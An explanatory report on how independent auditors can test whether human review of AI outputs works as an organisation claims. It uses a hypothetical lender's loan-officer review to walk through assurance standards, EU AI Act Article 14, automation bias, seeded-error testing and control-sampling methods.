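# Independent auditing of human-in-the-loop AI systems against stated risk controls

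## What is audited, by whom, and against what

In a human-in-the-loop AI system, a person reviews, approves or can change an output before or while it takes effect. Many organisations that use such systems count this person as a safeguard against the system's errors. An independent audit examines whether the safeguard matches the organisation's description of it. An auditor from outside the organisation compares that description with evidence and reports to people who have to rely on the description and cannot check it themselves.

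A hypothetical lender uses an AI system to read each loan application and recommend declining applicants who look too risky. A loan officer signs or overrides each recommendation. Under the lender's policy, "a trained officer reviews every recommendation to decline before it takes effect". This is a stated risk control, meaning a measure that an organisation says, in a policy, filing, contract or public commitment, limits a named risk. The risk here is that the lender turns away someone it should have lent to.

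A reader could take the lender's sentence as a claim about presence, operation or effect. Presence means that the control exists, with a training course and a box in the software for the officer's signature. Operation means that officers carry out the control as described, on every file and before the applicant hears of the refusal. Effect means that the control reduces the risk, so that fewer people are refused a loan by mistake. If officers sign files without opening them, the control is present but does not operate. A control can also operate without reducing the risk, for example if officers read every file carefully but miss the errors because their screen leaves out the payslip that the AI misread.

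### The person and the machine

The operator is the person who reviews or acts on the system's outputs, in this case the loan officer. (The EU AI Act uses "operator" differently, for providers, deployers and others.) The provider is the organisation that builds the AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work. If the lender bought its system from a software company, each will hold some of the evidence an auditor needs.

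The loan officer approves each output, and nothing takes effect without a signature. Other systems let outputs take effect by default while a person, such as the supervisor of a fleet of delivery robots, monitors them and steps in when something looks wrong. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, allows both arrangements, but they give an auditor very different evidence. Approval produces a record for every output, though the same record could follow half an hour's reading or a single click. Monitoring produces a record only when the person intervenes, so a shift with no interventions may mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody was looking.

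In both arrangements the operator is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. This need not come from laziness, because if the AI is right 19 times out of 20, so is an officer who always agrees with it, and hours of careful reading will mostly confirm its recommendations. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, list automation bias among the things an audit of human-AI interaction has to look for, but concede that no good benchmarks for it exist and that it is unclear where an evaluation should start.

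Organisations try to counter the tendency with operator-facing interventions, which are anything built to change what the operator notices or does, such as a warning, a display of the AI's confidence, an approval prompt, a forced delay, training or a stop control. Organisations can make claims about these too. An auditor can check a warning in the same way as a signature, by asking whether it is there, whether it appears when it should, and whether officers catch more errors because of it.

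### What an audit adds to a test

Suppose a data scientist at the lender runs the AI on last year's applications and finds that 5% of its recommendations to decline are wrong. This test may be a good one, but an outsider has only the lender's word for how the data scientist chose the applications, what counted as wrong, and whether an earlier run gave worse results.

Accountants have a settled way of closing this gap. Their general standard for work outside financial statements, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), sets out five elements of an engagement: a three-party relationship, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report. *Three party relationship*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), describes the parties. The responsible party answers for the subject matter, the users are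 those affected by that party's activities, and the practitioner examines the subject matter and must demonstrate independence. For the lender's control, the responsible party is the lender and the practitioner is an outside audit firm. The users might be a regulator, or an investor who buys the lender's loans. According to ICAEW's *The five elements*, at least one intended user must be someone other than the responsible party. A study that the loan department commissions only for its own use would therefore not be an assurance engagement.

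Criteria are the written standard against which the auditor judges the statement. Without agreement on them, competent people can look at the same data and reach opposite conclusions. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool discriminated against Black defendants because its rate of false alarms differed by race. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another measure, calibration, which means that a given score corresponds to the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. The two sides were applying different standards, so better statistics could not have settled the dispute. The lender's sentence could lead to a similar dispute over whether a twenty-second glance counts as a review, and somebody has to decide that before the auditor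 opens the first file.

The practitioner, not the responsible party, decides which procedures to use to gather evidence, when to carry them out, and how many to perform. ICAEW adds that the practitioner must pursue, as far as possible, anything that casts doubt on the responsible party's assertions. If the lender's auditor notices that one officer signed forty files in a minute, the auditor must investigate even if the sampling plan did not include that officer.

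The report must then convey how sure the auditor is. Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence in the conclusion, while limited assurance is a lower level that rests on less work. ICPAK's *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), a note by Kenya's accountancy institute on a standard for sustainability reporting, explains that the conclusion takes a negative form for limited assurance and a positive form for reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, the lender's auditor would write that nothing had come to light to suggest that the statement was materially wrong, and for reasonable assurance, that it was correct in all material respects.

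The level of assurance describes how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, not how strong the control is. An auditor might have reasonable assurance of a weak claim, such as that an officer signed every file, but only limited assurance that the officers' review prevents wrongful declines, which an applicant would want to know.

The terms "audit" and "assurance" have no settled meanings outside accounting. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use "audit" for a retrospective check of an AI system's outcomes and "assurance" for a broader, more constructive review that also covers how the system is built and run. Accountants use "assurance" to mean the confidence that an engagement gives its users, and this sense is more useful for judging a stated control.

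Benchmarking and red-teaming, the two most familiar ways of examining an AI model, lack most of these elements. A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of tasks, usually so that people can compare it with other models. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Both can be rigorous, but neither requires a claim to check or a reader who relies on the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or organisation, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. An audit, as the paper uses the term, may do either, and is a systematic examination by a qualified party whose purpose is to give assurance.

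They also warn against what they call abstraction errors, where an examiner studies one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole. Judging the lender's whole process by a benchmark of its AI would be this kind of error. The benchmark can show how many wrong recommendations reach the officers, but not how many the officers fail to catch. Testing the officers separately, without the AI, would not settle this either. Joint behaviour, meaning what the person and the AI system do together, may differ from what tests of either alone predict. For example, an officer who notices a wrong decline when the form shows no recommendation may accept it when the AI has already recommended it. Benchmark scores and red-team findings can still be part of the evidence in an audit of the lender, but not all of it.

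### Auditors inside and outside the organisation

An internal auditor works for the organisation under audit, and an external auditor does not. In large companies, both belong to an arrangement called the three lines of defence. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) traces this arrangement to a tension in financial auditing, where auditors need independence from the people they audit but get more done when those people cooperate. At the lender, the loan department's managers would check their officers' work day to day, an internal audit department would check the managers, and an outside firm would check the lender's public statements.

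Kim and colleagues note that internal audits carry a potential conflict of interest and that outside auditors may not get the data they need. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, thinks that the value of an internal audit for accountability depends on the power and independence of the unit that does it. When a product team examines its own product, he would rather call it an evaluation. Outside auditors can also lack independence. A consultant who helped the lender design its approval screen and later returned to audit it would be judging their own work.

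### How auditing came to AI

Auditing is much older than computers. Mökander dates modern financial auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts, and traces safety auditing to factories of the same century, where workers' unions wanted a way to hold employers to account. Social scientists later used "audit" to mean a field experiment that exposes discrimination. In the best-known example, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers fictitious résumés that differed only in the name, and those with white-sounding names drew 50% more calls.

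Early audits of algorithms drew more on these experiments than on accounting. Mökander dates the literature to a 2014 article by Sandvig and colleagues, *Auditing Algorithms*. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru, working as outsiders, tested commercial systems that classify faces by gender and found them significantly more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women. In 2020 Raji and colleagues introduced an end-to-end framework that a company could use to audit its own systems during development.

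The proposals of 2026 return to outside auditors but give them access to internal information. In January, Brundage and colleagues called for third parties with deep access to non-public information to verify the safety and security claims of the leading AI developers. They proposed four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how far readers can trust the results. In July, Illinois made such audits compulsory from 2028. Every large developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the Act and assess its internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California has since provided for audit standards and a register of AI auditors, and Virginia has ordered a study of licensing (Transparency Coalition, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). The federal government has relied on voluntary pledges.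 *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, with no deadline for completing the audit.

Almost none of this applies to the lender. The Illinois Act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models, and Brundage and colleagues expressly exclude companies that only deploy what others have built. They do say that audits of developers will need to be combined with assessments of how systems act in particular high-risk settings, and a loan office is plausibly such a setting. Human review also matters under the Illinois Act, because some of the catastrophic risks it covers, such as a cyberattack by a model, count only if the model acts "without meaningful human oversight". Whether a person's oversight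 was meaningful may therefore become a legal question even for the largest developers.

### The lender's figures

Each year the lender's AI recommends declining 10,000 loan applications. Of these recommendations, 500 (5%) are wrong, meaning that the lender's own rules, correctly applied, would have led to an approval. The figure of 500 is an assumption made for this example; a real lender would not know it. The lender does have a log, which shows an officer's signature on every file and 300 overridden recommendations.

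Two rates would describe how well the officers do. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that operators detect and correct, out of 500 at the lender. The false override rate is the share of correct AI outputs that operators wrongly change, out of the other 9,500. An auditor can't calculate either rate from the log, because it counts overrides without separating correct ones from incorrect ones, so anywhere from 0 to 300 of the overrides could be correct. If all 300 were, the catch rate is 60% and 200 people still lost a loan by mistake. If none were, the catch rate is zero, all 500 people lost their loans, and the lender approved 300 applications that its rules would have refused. An auditor could narrow this range with seeded errors, deliberately placing wrong outputs in the operators' work to see whether they catch them.

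## Turning a written control into a claim that can be tested

An auditor could hardly find evidence against the statement "a human reviews the output", because it would be true of very different reviews. The reviewer might be an experienced credit analyst or someone in their first week. They might see the whole application or only the AI's recommendation, and spend twenty minutes or five seconds on it. They might have the power to reverse the recommendation or only to send a comment to a manager.

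The lender's policy is more specific. Under it, a trained officer reviews every recommendation to decline before the decision takes effect. An auditor can use the log to check whether each review took place and whether it came before the decision took effect. But the policy does not specify what the training covers, which documents the officer has to read, how long a review should last, whether an officer needs anyone's consent to override the AI, or how many of the AI's errors officers may miss. The lender would comply with its policy whether its officers caught 490 of the year's 500 wrong recommendations or only 10.

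An auditor can fill some of these gaps with simple arithmetic. Reviewing 10,000 files for ten minutes each takes about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work for one full-time officer. If the lender sets aside a quarter of one full-time post for reviews, its officers have two and a half minutes per file. The auditor still cannot call this a failure, because nobody has said how long a review should take.

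### Suitable criteria

Under the accountants' standard ISAE 3000, a practitioner may accept an engagement only if the criteria are suitable and the intended users will have access to them. Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable.

Criteria are relevant if the results help users make decisions. An investor who wants to know whether the lender turns away good borrowers learns little from a count of signatures. Criteria are complete if they leave out nothing that could reasonably change those decisions. If the lender's criteria covered missed errors but not false overrides, an officer who overrode every recommendation would have a perfect record despite approving 9,500 applications that the lender's rules would refuse.

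Reliability means that different practitioners would reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. The word "reviews" does not meet this test, because auditors could disagree about whether a twenty-second glance counts. Neutrality means freedom from bias, and the lender would introduce bias if it left out the month when half its officers were on holiday. Understandability depends on the users. "Trained" may mean an hour of video to the lender but suggest a professional qualification to an applicant.

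It is hard to write a criterion for human review that is both relevant and reliable. Any two auditors would agree on whether a file has a signature, but a signature is weak evidence of how well the officer reviewed the file. "Careful consideration" is closer to what an applicant wants, but auditors would often disagree about whether it took place. A useful criterion falls between these, such as whether the officer opened the payslip before signing. The software can log this, so auditors would agree on the answer, and an officer who never opened the payslip is unlikely to have noticed if the AI misread it.

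### Article 14, clause by clause

European law already has written requirements for human oversight, and an auditor might hope to borrow criteria from them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) lists credit scoring among the uses the AI Act treats as high-risk, so Article 14 would matter to a lender in the EU. Having an officer sign each file would not change that, since under the Commission's draft guidelines human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk" (quoted in Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026).

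The table below sorts the provisions by what an auditor would have to establish. It follows the wording in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text from July 2026.

| Provision | Requirement | Kind of claim | Possible check at the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | The design lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use | Presence of tools; "effectively" points towards effect | Does the approval screen show what an officer needs to find an error? |
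| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Effect, but only as an aim | Do fewer people lose a loan by mistake? |
| 14(3) | Measures are in proportion to risk, autonomy and context; the provider builds them in or identifies them for the deployer | Presence, plus a judgement of proportion | Which measures did the software company supply, and which did it leave to the lender? |
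| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it | Presence of information; a test of understanding would go further | Can officers name the kinds of application that the AI often misreads? |
| 14(4)(b) | Overseers can remain aware of automation bias | Presence or effect, depending on the reading | Did officers get a warning, and do they still accept wrong recommendations? |
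| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Presence of tools; a test of skill would go further | Do officers know what a risk score of 70 means? |
| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or can override it | Presence of a power | Does the override button work without a manager's consent? |
| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can intervene or stop the system in a safe state | Presence; a drill would show operation | What happens to half-processed applications after a stop? |
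| 14(5) | For remote biometric identification, two competent people separately verify a match before anyone acts on it | Operation | None, since the lender does not use such a system |

Most of these requirements concern presence. Paragraph 4 says that the provider must supply the system so that overseers are "enabled" to do various things, and a provider can meet that requirement even if an officer who can override the AI never does. Some of its clauses go a little beyond presence because they depend on whether an officer can interpret a risk score. Even a well-informed officer may miss errors, though, so a test of understanding would not establish an effect on the risk.

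Paragraph 5 contains the clearest requirement about operation. It specifies how many people must act, what each must do and at what point, so an auditor could check it against the records of individual cases. It applies only to remote biometric identification, and the law may lift it for police, migration, border and asylum work where two checks are considered disproportionate. The requirement about effect is mainly in paragraph 2, which gives no figure. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) criticised the draft Act for demanding effective oversight without much guidance on how to achieve it. The final text still sets no threshold for effectiveness.

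Article 14 also places its duties mainly on the provider, while the officers work for the deployer. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An audit of the lender would need both articles, because good software would do little to reduce the risk if an officer had no time to use it.

### What "aware" can require

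Article 14(4)(b) is the hardest clause to turn into a criterion because it concerns awareness, which is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to notify. A provider would add a line to the manual saying that people tend to trust machines too much, and an auditor would only have to check that the line was there. They reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and that requirement would mean little if nobody assessed whether the measures worked. In their view, if automation bias occurs, that could itself be evidence that a provider or deployer has failed in the duty.

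Automation bias is difficult to prove. An officer who accepts one wrong recommendation may simply have made a mistake, so showing bias usually requires evidence from many decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier think re-enacting the work as an experiment would probably cost too much for a court case. They expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of the review, including what the overseers knew about automation bias and whether the time stamps on their decisions suggest inattention.

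An auditor also has to know which outputs are wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a provider that promises its hiring system will select minority groups at no less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the output fails the provider's own test. But a person overseeing the system might still judge it fair, and EU discrimination law does not have to follow the provider's statistic. The lender's auditor has an easier task as long as "wrong" means contrary to the lender's own rules. If those rules discriminate, an officer could apply them perfectly and still leave a fundamental right unprotected.

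Among the causes of automation bias, the provider controls the interface and the instructions, and the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty for the causes they control, although the Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's obligations. They also warn that a provider could overcorrect by designing its system to encourage doubt so that it looks compliant. The lender's officers would then override correct recommendations more often.

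Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, suggests a way to test behaviour instead of a state of mind. Its non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025) recommends a "forced error" mode for this clause. The provider builds a function that deliberately produces wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it in testing and training to see whether people notice. In AESIA's example of a system that proposes welfare payments, the mode suggests an amount out of line with a family's income, and the official has to mark it as wrong and enter the right range. AESIA would confine the mode to test environments, since a deliberate error in live work could lead to a real mistake. The exercise measures whether people catch errors, not whether they are aware of a bias. An officer may know about automation bias and still miss the misread payslip. Catching the error is the better criterion for an audit because the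 applicant's loan depends on it.

Complying with the awareness clause would not show that a person had really made the decision. Laux and Ruschemeier point to the SCHUFA case, in which the EU's Court of Justice considered a credit score that lenders used. The Court read data protection law to mean that a decision can count as automated if it rests decisively on an earlier automated one, even where a person has the formal power to decide. The lender could therefore train its officers well, satisfy both articles of the AI Act, and still be making automated decisions.

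### Checklists and experiments

Langer and colleagues expect compliance tests to fall between two extremes. One is a checklist drawn from Article 14, with items such as whether the overseer has heard about the tendency to trust AI too much, whether they have had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. Auditors are used to this format and it costs little, but an organisation could tick every box while its overseers missed most errors. One could also keep adding items, such as the overseer's skills or the longest permissible shift, and it is unclear how often the checklist should be repeated.

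An experiment is at the other end of the range. Overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers detect bad outputs, intervene when they should, and override accurately. Researchers could also compare several designs, such as different ways of explaining an output, and keep the one that helps most. An experiment gives direct evidence of effectiveness, but it requires people who know how to run studies of human behaviour, and a result from one setting may not hold in another. A hospital could not assume that its radiologists would perform like the lender's officers. Even at the lender, an update to the AI or a change of staff might make last year's result obsolete.

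In an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU AI Act was still a proposal, a researcher called for randomised controlled trials of human oversight as part of the conformity assessment for high-risk systems. The researcher reported an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice, and argued that a system should not be used in its existing form if human oversight could not prevent its biases.

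Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first, then an experiment if the checklist results are unclear. This would save money, but the worst cases might never lead to an experiment, because an organisation with excellent paperwork and inattentive reviewers would still get clear checklist results. It would be safer to choose the method according to the claim. A checklist can support a claim that a control is present, and records of individual cases can support a claim that it is operating. A claim that the control has an effect needs a test of whether reviewers catch errors, however good the paperwork is.

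### Standards in draft

Technical standards may eventually supply some of the missing detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing harmonised standards to help organisations comply with the AI Act. They originally planned one document on logging, transparency and human oversight, but have since split it into parts. iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* lists Part 1 as covering only logging, and CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists Part 2 as covering transparency.

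Part 3, numbered prEN 18229-3, now covers human oversight. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and invited comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). It covers requirements as well as terminology, concepts and guidance, and DIN says it is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The draft is not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to specify how many minutes a loan officer should spend on a file.

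The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), which became a draft international standard in November 2025. The German standards institute, DIN, held a public enquiry on the draft until 16 February 2026. An auditor can use the document to judge whether an approach is sensible, but it sets no requirements for organisations to meet. A separate ISO project on how organisations should implement human-machine teaming is meant to specify requirements but is at an early stage.

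The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) announce further guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements. The duties for systems such as the lender's now start on 2 December 2027, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*. Laux and Ruschemeier would like the harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that organisations have to keep up with new findings. That would keep the standards current, but two auditors who read the research differently might reach different conclusions about the same lender. For now, the lender, its auditor and the people who rely on the report have to settle the details among themselves.

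### Testing the reviewer's position

Researchers have begun to describe what those details should cover. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. By its account, oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe. In the least demanding form, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection is harder, because the person has to recognise a bad output and decide whether to override it. The most demanding form is synergy, in which the person corrects errors and leaves good outputs alone well enough that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The lender's policy does not specify which of these forms the lender is promising.

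The framework then breaks the reviewer's job into preconditions that an auditor can examine one at a time. To monitor well, the officer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. If the screen leaves out the payslip, training will not help. If the payslip is there but behind three menus, the officer may not notice the discrepancy. To intervene, the officer must have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action must be feasible. An override that requires a two-page memo is formally available, but an officer with thirty files waiting will rarely use it.

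Gaube and colleagues turn this into a template for documenting who oversees what. They distinguish people who check single outputs, people who watch the system over time, and people who enforce the rules. They tried the template on four cases. In one, an AI scores recorded job interviews, and poor sound makes its transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English. A hiring manager can see a warning about transcription errors and ignore the score. Filling in the template revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave oversight to the other.

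Under the completed form, the hiring manager is still supposed to intervene according to training, duties and discretion. An auditor could confirm that the warning appears, but could not say that a manager who ignored it had done anything wrong. An auditor could test a rule such as "above a word error rate of 20%, the manager assesses the applicant without the score".

In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) go further and want organisations to stop relying on nominal human-in-the-loop claims. They call it "fictional human oversight" when a reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. Instead, they propose explicit tests of whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to do the job, and whether the organisation protects them when they disagree with the machine. At the lender, an auditor could test expertise by giving officers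 sample files, time by comparing staff hours with the number of files, evidence by looking at the approval screen, and authority by finding out what happened to officers who often overrode the AI.

Their suggested indicators include the average review time per case, the share of seeded errors that reviewers detect, and how often reviewers override or escalate. The paper is a perspective piece with no new data, and it sets no pass marks. They warn that people often misread a high rate of unchanged approvals, which may mean either that the AI is very good or that the review is only a formality. The lender's officers approve 97% of recommendations to decline, which fits either explanation.

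### Precise criteria and gaming

An organisation that knows the exact criterion can aim to meet it and neglect its purpose. Suppose the lender promises an average review time of at least 90 seconds. An officer who spends ten seconds on each of 39 files and leaves the fortieth open during an hour's lunch averages about 100 seconds. Or suppose a regulator believes that about 5% of recommendations are wrong and so expects officers to override about 5% of them. Officers could meet that expectation by overriding 500 of 10,000 files at random, but on average they would correct only 25 of the 500 wrong recommendations and would wrongly change 475 correct ones.

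This is a serious objection to choosing criteria carelessly, but vague criteria don't prevent the same behaviour. Under the lender's present policy, an officer who wants to avoid work doesn't have to game anything, because a five-second glance already counts as a review. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete and testable standards, virtually any implementation could pass as compliant. An organisation could afterwards defend whatever it happened to do as the best possible option. With a precise criterion, an auditor can at least notice the hour-long lunch and propose a better measure next year.

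Some criteria are also much harder to game than others. Counts of signatures or minutes are easy to game because an officer can produce both without reading anything. A test with seeded errors is harder to cheat if officers can't tell which files are seeded, because the easiest way to pass is to find the errors. Measuring the false override rate along with the catch rate removes the incentive to override everything or nothing. The lender could still put its best officers on duty during the test, so the auditor has to choose the time and the files. With those precautions, precise criteria are the better choice.

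### The lender's sentence, rewritten

The lender's policy, "a trained officer reviews every recommendation to decline before it takes effect", can become three claims. The thresholds are illustrative, and a real lender would have to agree on them with the people who rely on the report.

The claim of presence reads, "Throughout 2026, every officer with permission to sign a recommendation to decline had passed the lender's credit course and a test on reading the AI's output. The approval screen gave them the full application, all supporting documents and an override button they could use without anyone else's consent." An auditor can compare the list of permissions with the training records, inspect the approval screen and try the button.

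To make a claim about the control's operation, the lender could say: "For at least 99% of recommendations to decline in 2026, one of these officers opened the application and every supporting document, and wrote a reason for the decision in their own words, before the applicant heard of the refusal." The original policy promised this for every file, so a single lapse would make it false. A tolerance of 1% allows up to 100 lapses a year, and users can decide in advance whether to accept that many. An officer can open a document without reading it, so this claim provides no evidence about errors.

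The claim of effect is: "In 2026 officers detected and corrected at least 50% of the AI's wrong recommendations to decline and changed no more than 1% of the correct ones. A recommendation is wrong if the lender's rules, correctly applied, would have led to an approval." On the lender's figures, officers would have to approve at least 250 of the 500 applicants whom the AI would wrongly refuse, and could wrongly approve no more than 95 others. The log does not support a claim of 80%, which would require 400 corrections, because it shows only 300 overrides of any kind. Even at 50%, as many as 250 people a year could still lose a loan by mistake, which the original sentence does not make clear.

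## Methods from financial audit: testing whether a control is carried out

Financial auditors have long had to find out whether people carry out the checks their employers describe. A company's accounts depend on many of these checks, such as a manager's approval of every large payment. In the United States, the auditors of larger listed companies give an opinion on these checks as well as on the accounts. They follow *AS 2201*, a standard written by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the regulator that inspects their work.

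AS 2201 deals with errors in financial statements rather than wrongly refused loans. Its steps still suit the lender's claim of operation, which is that officers open every document and write a reason on at least 99% of files.

### The steps of a control test

The auditor begins with a risk assessment of what could go wrong and where. At the lender, the AI might misread a payslip, apply an outdated rule or mix up two applicants with the same name. The auditor then identifies the controls that should stop each error and spends most time where a failure would do most harm. AS 2201 lists features that make a control riskier and so call for more evidence, including complex judgements, a change of key staff, and reliance on an individual instead of software. The officers' review depends on individuals and their judgement, so it needs more testing than a software rule that blocks the refusal letter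 until someone signs.

The auditor then does a walkthrough, following one application from its arrival to the refusal letter and using the same screens and documents as the staff. At each important point, the auditor asks the people involved what they are supposed to do and what they do when something looks odd. An officer might mention something that isn't in the policy, such as that scanned payslips sometimes open as blank pages, or that the letters go out at midnight whether or not anyone has signed. A walkthrough can become a formality. The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), a warning to auditors about common failings, describes firms that only confirmed that nothing significant had changed, or relied on what they remembered from earlier audits.

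The auditor then tests the control's design. A control is well designed if it would prevent or detect errors when people with the necessary authority and competence operate it as prescribed. If the lender's approval screen does not show the payslip, the design fails, and the auditor has little reason to check whether officers follow the control.

This test assumes that a competent person who follows the steps will find the error. That is reasonable for an accountant re-adding a column of figures but less safe for a loan officer, because automation bias can affect even people with the necessary skill and authority.

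A test of operation checks whether people carried out the control as designed. Evidence is stronger when it covers a longer period or comes from closer to the date of the conclusion, so an auditor who tests in June has to update the result at the end of the year. The practice alert describes a team that tested highly subjective controls three to six months before year end and then only asked whether anything had changed. This would leave a serious gap at the lender if the AI had been updated in September, because the June files would show how officers reviewed the version before the update.

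Finally, the auditor evaluates any deviations, cases where officers did not do what the control prescribes. Under AS 2201, a control can be effective despite some deviations, but the auditor has to assess their significance. Skipping a document because the server was down is less worrying than skipping documents every Friday. The severity of a deficiency depends on how likely it is to let an error through and how large that error could be, not on whether an error has already got through. The most serious deficiencies are material weaknesses, and a single one prevents the auditor from calling the company's internal control effective.

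A second control can make up for a weak one only if it is precise enough to catch errors that matter. Suppose a manager at the lender rechecks a random 1,000 of the 10,000 recommendations each year. Even a manager who caught every error in the sample would find only about 50 of the 500 wrong recommendations, so the recheck could not make up for officers who caught none.

### Four kinds of evidence

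AS 2201 ranks four procedures by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, with an example of each at the lender.

| Procedure | What the auditor does | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks officers how they review a file | Officers may describe the policy instead of their habits |
| Observation | Sits beside an officer for a morning | Officers may take more care when someone is watching |
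| Inspection | Reads the logs, written reasons and override records | An officer can open a document without reading it |
| Re-performance | Decides the same file afresh and compares the result with the officer's | The auditor may make the same mistake as the officer |

Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. If the organisation keeps good records, inspection is often the easiest way to add to it. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, calls for qualified reviewers with manageable caseloads and a log of each time a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reasons. This log would be useful to the lender's auditor, but it omits the files on which officers agreed with the AI. Any automation bias would be in those files, which is why the lender's claim requires a written reason for every decision.

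When an auditor re-performs an officer's review of an AI recommendation, seeing the recommendation first may draw the auditor to the same wrong answer as the officer. It would be better for the auditor to decide before looking at the recommendation. The auditor could also work through the file twice, first with only what the officer's screen showed and then with everything the lender held. This would show whether the officer missed an error that was visible on the screen or the screen left out the information needed to catch it.

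### How many files to test

Re-performing all 10,000 reviews would take too long, so the auditor draws a random sample. Suppose officers skip a required step in a share *p* of files. The chance that a sample of *n* files contains no lapses is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor picks a tolerable rate, which is the highest share of lapses that the report's users would accept, and a level of confidence. The sample has to be large enough that a clean result would be unlikely if the true rate were as high as the tolerable rate. Solving for *n* gives:

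n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − tolerable rate)

With 95% confidence and a tolerable rate of 5%, the required sample is ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4 files, which the auditor rounds up to 59. If all 59 files comply, the auditor can be 95% confident that officers lapse in fewer than 5% of files. The lender promised a stricter limit of 1%, which requires a sample of 299 files.

The formula works only for a sample with no lapses. If one of the 59 files contains a lapse, the true lapse rate could be almost 8%. An auditor who wants to allow for one lapse should plan for 93 files from the start. Adding 34 files only after finding a lapse in the first 59 gives the lender a second chance to pass, which raises the risk of accepting a true lapse rate of 5% from about 5% to 7.5%.

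A random sample can also miss lapses confined to a small group of files. If one officer skips the documents on Friday afternoons, and those files make up 2% of the year's total, a sample of 59 has a 30% chance of containing none of them.

The auditor may not need to sample anything that the software records, because a search of the log could show which documents officers opened in all 10,000 files. The auditor would then have to test the log, since the practice alert criticises firms that relied on computer-generated reports without sufficiently testing the controls over their accuracy and completeness. The auditor could, for example, process a few dummy applications, leave a document unopened, and check whether the log shows the gap.

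If the auditor draws 59 signed files and every one complies, this supports the claim that reviews take place but provides almost no evidence about whether they catch wrong AI recommendations. An officer could skip a step in any file, but only one file in twenty contains a wrong recommendation to catch. A sample of 59 files therefore contains about three on average (59 × 0.05 = 2.95), and about 5% of such samples contain none.

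Officers who missed all three errors would pass this test, because it only checks whether they followed the steps. The auditor could re-perform all 59 reviews, which would take about ten hours at ten minutes each, and might find that officers had caught all three errors. But officers who catch only half of the AI's errors would also catch all three one time in eight. Estimating the catch rate requires a sample with many more wrong recommendations.

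### The management review control

The closest precedent in accounting for the loan officer's job is the management review control, in which a manager compares reported figures with expected ones and investigates large differences. A typical example is a monthly comparison of spending with the budget. The manager, like the loan officer, judges figures that came from elsewhere, and often leaves only a signature as a record.

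According to the practice alert, checking that someone signed off a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the control is effective. The alert also warns auditors against concluding that a control works because they found no errors in the accounts. The lender could make a similar mistake if it took a lack of complaints as evidence that reviews are done well, because refused applicants seldom know when the AI has misread their payslip.

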